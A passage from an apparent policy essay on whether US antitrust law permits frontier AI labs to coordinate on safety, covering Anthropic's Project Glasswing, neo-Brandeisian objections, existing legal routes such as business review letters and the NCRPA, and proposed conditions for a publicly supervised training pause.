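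The other concern is the confidential exchange between members, who could use it to share release plans as well as safety warnings. The same measure can also serve both safety and profit. When leading labs began cooperating to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, they could say that copies often lack safeguards, but they also stood to lose less business to cheap imitations.

### Project Glasswing

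Project Glasswing is a harder case because Anthropic used it to decide who could use a valuable model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain important software, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

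Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that the project might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The partners share technical information and best practices in private, and the Justice Department has maintained that exchanging information can be illegal even without price fixing. Access also gives the partners an advantage, since Google can repair its browser while competing browser makers wait, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security firms lack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not in the group, and Singh could not tell how Anthropic had chosen the members. She thinks a court might treat the exclusion as a joint refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se.

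Singh's claim about exclusion faces a legal difficulty because a company may normally choose its own customers, so Anthropic could refuse to supply OpenAI without violating section 1. A plaintiff would have to show that the partners agreed to keep others out, and Anthropic seems to have selected the partners itself. The information sharing would also be defensible if it were limited to security. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the next year Congress passed a temporary exemption for such exchanges.

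Singh also suspects that companies exaggerate danger to justify withholding their products. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, and the large-scale harms it feared did not follow. Singh says some critics call the secrecy around Mythos a marketing gimmick. But she reports that Mythos found flaws that expert reviewers had missed for decades, which is stronger evidence of danger than a prediction. Anthropic shortened the partners' advantage on June 9, when it released a model of the same class for general use. Because the new model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker one, outside security firms may still have had less help than the partners.

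Even if Glasswing is legal, Singh is right that one company decided whose systems would become safe first. The White House did ask Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos any further, apparently because of concerns about its hacking ability, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. But an informal request gives an excluded company no criteria to meet and no one to appeal to.

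Singh suggests that Anthropic continue the project but ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Officials could check how long the exclusive access needed to last and whether partners were using the model to improve their own products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. A letter would not rule out a later lawsuit, but it would involve someone other than Anthropic in the decision.

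### Which replies can the critics accept?

Defenders of private rules point out that public ones are slow or absent. Congress has not enacted binding limits on frontier training, although Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability. The critics can accept this description, and some accept that labs may talk in the meantime. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for such talks. But the critics do not accept that the labs gain Congress's authority because Congress is slow. The engineers' society made a similar appeal to public safety in 1978, and the Court told it to take the argument to Congress.

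The companies' technical knowledge is a better argument for consulting them than for letting them decide. A lab's staff can study a model before anyone outside has seen it, so officials who ignored them would write bad rules. Medicine has a workable division of labour. Drug companies design and pay for clinical trials, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug may go on sale. Critics can easily accept that arrangement, but it requires a government with enough experts to check what companies tell it, and the United States may not yet have enough for AI.

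The critics have little reason to object to standards that exclude no one. A published test for whether a model helps people make weapons, or a common form for reporting accidents, can help a small developer that could not afford to design its own. One contributor to the Chamber's survey thought a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. The critics would still want to know what such a test costs and whether a developer needs a competitor's permission to pass it.

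Antimonopoly critics have the most trouble answering the reply that rejecting a private agreement may leave no safeguard at all. If labs may not limit the race together and Congress does not limit it, each lab's executives will decide alone how much danger to create. The public has not authorised those decisions either, so an objection based on accountability applies to the race as well as to a pact to slow it.

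Khan's experience with social media suggests that voluntary promises can make legislation seem less urgent and then fail. That risk is real, but not inevitable. Amodei asked for a waiver in September and proposed binding legislation in November, so a lab can seek both. Whether a flawed private limit is better than none depends largely on how soon one expects a disaster. Bedoya thinks the danger is exaggerated, so he gives up little by rejecting the limit. Khan takes the danger more seriously, and until Congress acts she is relying partly on officials she does not trust.

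## On what terms could a neo-Brandeisian accept a safety agreement?

Hanley and Rao gave the most direct neo-Brandeisian answer in October 2026. They reject an antitrust exemption for the labs but propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, had earlier described the kind of coordination he supports. In *State Antimonopoly Enforcement Must Be a Guardian of American Democracy. Here’s How*, a 2025 essay in The Sling, he backed a proposed New York council through which nail salons would jointly set wages and working standards. Salon workers breathe toxic chemicals for very low pay, but an owner who spends more on safety can lose customers to one who doesn't. California has a similar council for fast food, on which franchisors, franchisees and workers sit. In 2024 it set a minimum wage of $20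 an hour.

The salon owners' problem resembles the labs' race, and Hanley's solution lets competitors agree even on pay and prices. But a legislature creates the council, and the people who bear the harm can have seats on it. An AI council on this model would take its authority from a statute and include small developers, engineers and members of the public alongside the leading labs. Hanley's essay does not propose an AI council. He wanted states to use this power to counterbalance dominant companies, so he would probably not let the labs run such a council themselves.

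### Public rules in place of private pacts

Most of the school would rather regulate the labs than let them cooperate. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) call it "folly" to wait for a technology's problems to appear before acting, and want the government to shape the AI industry in advance. They propose structural separation, non-discrimination rules, public options and cooperative governance. They also call competition from open-source AI a "false promise", so they expect less from open models than Khan's FTC did.

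*Structural separation* stops a company that controls one stage of production from competing at another. Congress imposed it on railroads in 1906 by barring them from hauling most goods they produced. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping model developers out of other AI markets and stopping chip designers such as Nvidia from investing in model developers such as OpenAI.

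Separating cloud companies from AI labs might reduce catastrophic risk a little by removing investors who press for an early release. It would not slow the race between labs, and might speed it up if the cloud companies then sold computing power to anyone who could pay. But a cloud company without its own lab could report very large training runs to the government more credibly, because it would have less reason to protect one lab or accuse another.

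*Non-discrimination rules* require a company to serve its customers on similar terms. Hanley wants states to impose these rules on dominant firms by treating the firms as common carriers, as the law treats railroads. Ohio's attorney general has sued to have Google classified as a common carrier. A similar neutrality rule for model providers would require Anthropic, for example, to sell access to its models to a start-up that competes with its coding tools, at about the price other customers pay.

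Such a rule would limit a lab's power over businesses that depend on it, but could also hinder precautions. Anthropic discriminated when it gave Claude Mythos to selected companies so that they could repair their software first. A well-written rule could allow this if the conditions for access were public and applied to everyone, much as a railroad may require every customer to pack explosives safely. A lab could then restrict a model that is good at hacking to organisations that pass a security check, as long as small firms could take the same check.

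A *public option* is a service that the government offers alongside private ones, as it does with libraries and universities. A public computing centre would let independent researchers study dangerous models without asking a lab for chips. It could also train the experts the government needs to check labs' claims. If the government used the centre to build its own frontier model, though, it might add another competitor to the race.

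*Cooperative governance* gives the members of an enterprise a say in running it. Small developers could jointly own a testing laboratory, as farmers do grain elevators, and share costs that none could afford alone. This would help them meet a safety standard without restraining the leading labs.

None of these measures limits how fast a lab may train a model, so a neo-Brandeisian who fears a catastrophe would also need a public safety law, which Khan wants, or an agreement under public supervision.

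### What existing law protects

Labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests, according to the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The available routes give very different protection:

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue | Suits by states, private plaintiffs and the FTC, or by the department if it changes its mind |
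| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts must use the rule of reason for qualifying joint work, and notified ventures owe single damages | Unreasonable restraints, and anything outside the notified work |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Members gain a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims | Conduct outside the approved agreement |
| State regulation | Federal antitrust law does not reach conduct that a state authorises and actively supervises | Anything the state does not really supervise |
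| Law that orders a pause | Each lab is obeying the law, so its compliance is not a conspiracy | Extra promises that the labs make to each other |

To get a *business review letter*, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. The department can say it doesn't intend to challenge the plan, decline to take a position, or warn that it might sue. It publishes the request and its reply. The procedure covers only future conduct, so labs could not use it for cooperation already under way. Singh thinks a letter makes a government lawsuit much less likely. She would also use the review to stop shared best practices from becoming standards that keep other companies out. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for "prompt (!)" answers, which matters when a new model may arrive within months.

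Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), companies sign a contract for joint research, testing or production and notify both agencies. A court must weigh the effects of qualifying work on competition instead of applying the per se rule, even in a case under a similar state law. Notification also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In a hypothetical case where customers proved losses of $200 million, ordinary defendants would owe $600 million, but members of a notified venture would owe $200 million.

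Labs could probably use the NCRPA for joint attempts to break each other's safeguards, or for shared measures of model reliability. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the act's protection against the per se rule depends on a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify. A pause would not qualify, because the act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell and most agreements that limit their other research.

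The NCRPA also covers organisations that write standards, but only if their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so it doesn't shield companies that pack a meeting, as the steel conduit makers did. Congress thus rewards the kind of procedure neo-Brandeisians want.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement after finding conditions that may directly threaten national defence. Officials oversee the meetings, and the attorney general must publish a finding that no less anticompetitive agreement would work. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020, officials used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

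Neo-Brandeisians could approve of much in that procedure, especially the published finding and the expiry date. But Congress wrote the statute mainly to help the country produce what it needs in an emergency, and a plaintiff could argue that a slowdown does the opposite. Trump, who opposes a slowdown, would also have to initiate the agreement.

State governments can also let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law, according to *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026). The argument rests on *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a state's own programme. California had limited the sale of raisins to keep up their price, which affected buyers everywhere because the state grew nearly all the country's raisins. California, where several leading AI labs have their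 headquarters, might try to regulate the pace of AI in a similar way.

A state would have to regulate the agreement, not just permit it. In Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity*, a critic of a California law on drivers' bargaining argues that the law merely declares private coordination immune without genuinely regulating it. A state that wanted to protect a slowdown would need its own engineers to judge when a model was too dangerous and when work could resume. Congress could still override the state.

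### Felstead's proposals for new protection

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA so that it could cover a safety pause. The labs would have to show that the pause reduced a specific risk, and agree to it through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". These limits should appeal to neo-Brandeisians. But the amendment might give labs less protection than they expect, because the NCRPA requires courts to consider factors "affecting competition". A judge could apply the rule of reason and still refuse to count lives saved outside the market, as the Supreme Court refused to consider the engineers' safety defence in 1978. Congress would also have to instruct courts to weigh that benefit.

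Felstead's proposal on information sharing follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks. He sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers certain exchanges between labs. He also supports the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute. It would exempt "information or assistance" that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce a danger from frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that would otherwise be illegal.

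A neo-Brandeisian would worry about the word "assistance", which labs might stretch to cover help in carrying out a pause. The draft's safeguard also depends on federal enforcers, and customers harmed by an exempt exchange could not recover their losses. The 2015 law is a better model in one respect, because its exemption expressly excludes price fixing, boycotts and exchanges about future competitive plans. Adding those limits to the draft would address most of the objection and still allow a lab to warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw.

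Felstead's other option is for the agencies to issue guidance that creates a safe harbour for safety research or promises to judge it under the rule of reason. He concedes that the market-share limit in the old collaboration guidelines would probably not help frontier labs. Felstead reports that several groups have since asked the agencies to protect safety work in their new guidance. But guidance would not bind the states. Eleven states and the District of Columbia sent the agencies a joint comment, which the law firm Wiley treats as a sign of their own enforcement priorities (*State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, 2026).

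One of the Chamber's experts objected to any guidance that lets officials trade competition for safety. The expert thought such trade-offs were beyond the agencies' competence, and that companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. Kanter made a similar argument when he refused to choose among public values. This argument is a good reason to leave that choice to Congress, and some senators have tried to make it. Semafor's Ashley Gold reported their attempt in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), four days after Amodei asked for a waiver.

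### Six conditions

A neo-Brandeisian could accept Felstead's demand for transparency and time limits but would ask for more, because even a useful agreement can give its members power over others. The six conditions below are inferred from the school's cases and arguments, not taken from a single author's test.

- *Public supervision.* Someone who does not compete with the labs must be able to veto or change what they decide, as the Supreme Court required for North Carolina's dentists.
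- *Published terms.* Customers and small developers must be able to see what the labs have promised each other. Details that would help an attacker can go to the supervisor alone.
- *Entry open to small firms.* Any developer may join on equal terms and help write the rules, and the cost must not keep it out.
- *Narrow scope.* The agreement covers only a named danger, and is as limited as the Chicago grain rule that Brandeis upheld.
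- *An end date.* The agreement lapses unless the supervisor finds new evidence for renewing it.
- *No control over price or access.* The labs may not discuss prices, divide up customers or persuade cloud companies to shut out developers who refuse to join.

The last condition is a problem for a slowdown, because if the labs cannot put pressure on outsiders, a developer that stays out can overtake them. A legislature can bind everyone, but the dressmakers' Guild broke the law by trying to bind a whole trade privately. The case for a public rule therefore grows stronger the more a slowdown depends on every developer complying.

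Applied to the four kinds of safety arrangement, the conditions give these results:

| Arrangement | Likely verdict | Condition that matters most | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Acceptable if labs leave out prices, release dates and training plans | Published terms | Partly stated: Hanley and Rao accept structured talks, and Singh would limit sharing to security risks. The other details are inferred |
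| Common testing standard | Acceptable if small developers can help write it and afford the tests | Open entry | Inferred from Wu's warning about the manipulation of standards |
| Coordinated slowdown by private agreement | Unacceptable | Public supervision | Partly stated: Hanley and Rao reject an exemption. Opposition to the pact itself is inferred |
| Coordinated slowdown under public supervision | Possibly acceptable if it meets all six conditions | Narrow scope and an end date | Inferred |
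| Merger of labs | Unacceptable | No control over price or access | Partly stated: Khan refused to trade competition for promises about the greater good. Its application to labs is inferred |

A testing standard's fairness could depend on its cost. A $5 million test would hardly affect a lab that spends billions on computing power, but could ruin a start-up. The supervisor could charge labs according to revenue, or exempt models too weak to pose the danger that the test measures. A merger would fail a neo-Brandeisian's terms because it has no end date and puts the combined lab's prices and customers under one management, even if its models become safer.

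A slowdown that met all six conditions might begin when a model fails a published safety test of its ability to break into computers. A public supervisor would review the result and approve a 90-day pause on training models above the same level. The pause would be announced the same day, and any developer could challenge it. Meanwhile, labs could still sell existing models, cut prices and improve their safeguards. Training would resume on the ninetieth day unless the supervisor found that the danger remained.

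In this example, the official makes most of the important decisions and the labs supply technical evidence. Neo-Brandeisians could accept it largely because it is closer to regulation than to a private agreement. Labs that wanted only legal permission to manage the race themselves would gain little from it.

### What if the supervisor is late or captured?

The hardest objection is that these conditions depend on a government that may not act in time or in the public interest. Congress often takes longer to pass a major law than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning. And since *Slaughter*, a supervisor at the FTC would answer to the president.

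Neo-Brandeisian writers themselves provide evidence for this objection. Hanley wrote in *The Corner Newsletter* in May 2026 that Trump had intervened directly in several antitrust settlements. In July the Open Markets Institute said his administration "all but suspends federal enforcement". It seems odd to ask labs to wait for approval from officials the movement distrusts so much. One of the Chamber's experts, who favoured review letters, also wished for "more confidence" in today's agencies.

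Neo-Brandeisians can fairly reply that capture is also a reason to refuse a waiver, because a president who could corrupt a supervisor could also grant exemptions to favoured companies. Meanwhile, each lab can take many precautions on its own.

The best way to guard against capture is to divide supervision. Hanley was writing about Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill to strengthen the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to review the government's antitrust settlements to protect the public interest. Congress could require a similar review of safety agreements. The Justice Department would publish a proposed agreement, outsiders would comment, and a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, would decide whether it met the conditions. Congress could also give state officials the right to object. Capture would still be possible, but a company would have to influence several institutions at once.

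Public comment and a hearing could take months, so Congress or a state could settle the terms in advance. For example, a failed test might trigger an automatic 14-day pause, which would end unless a judge or supervisor extended it. A pause that short could do little lasting damage to competition, and smaller developers would know the rules beforehand. Amodei's proposed waiting period for self-improvement could work this way if a statute set it.

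That answer still depends on someone passing the law before the emergency. If a dangerous model appeared first, each lab could stop on its own and warn the public, but the labs could not promise one another to stay stopped without antitrust risk. Enforcers might decline to sue over an agreed pause of a few weeks, and customers would have only small losses to claim. A year-long pause would be much more likely to draw lawsuits, because customers' losses and the labs' private power would keep growing.
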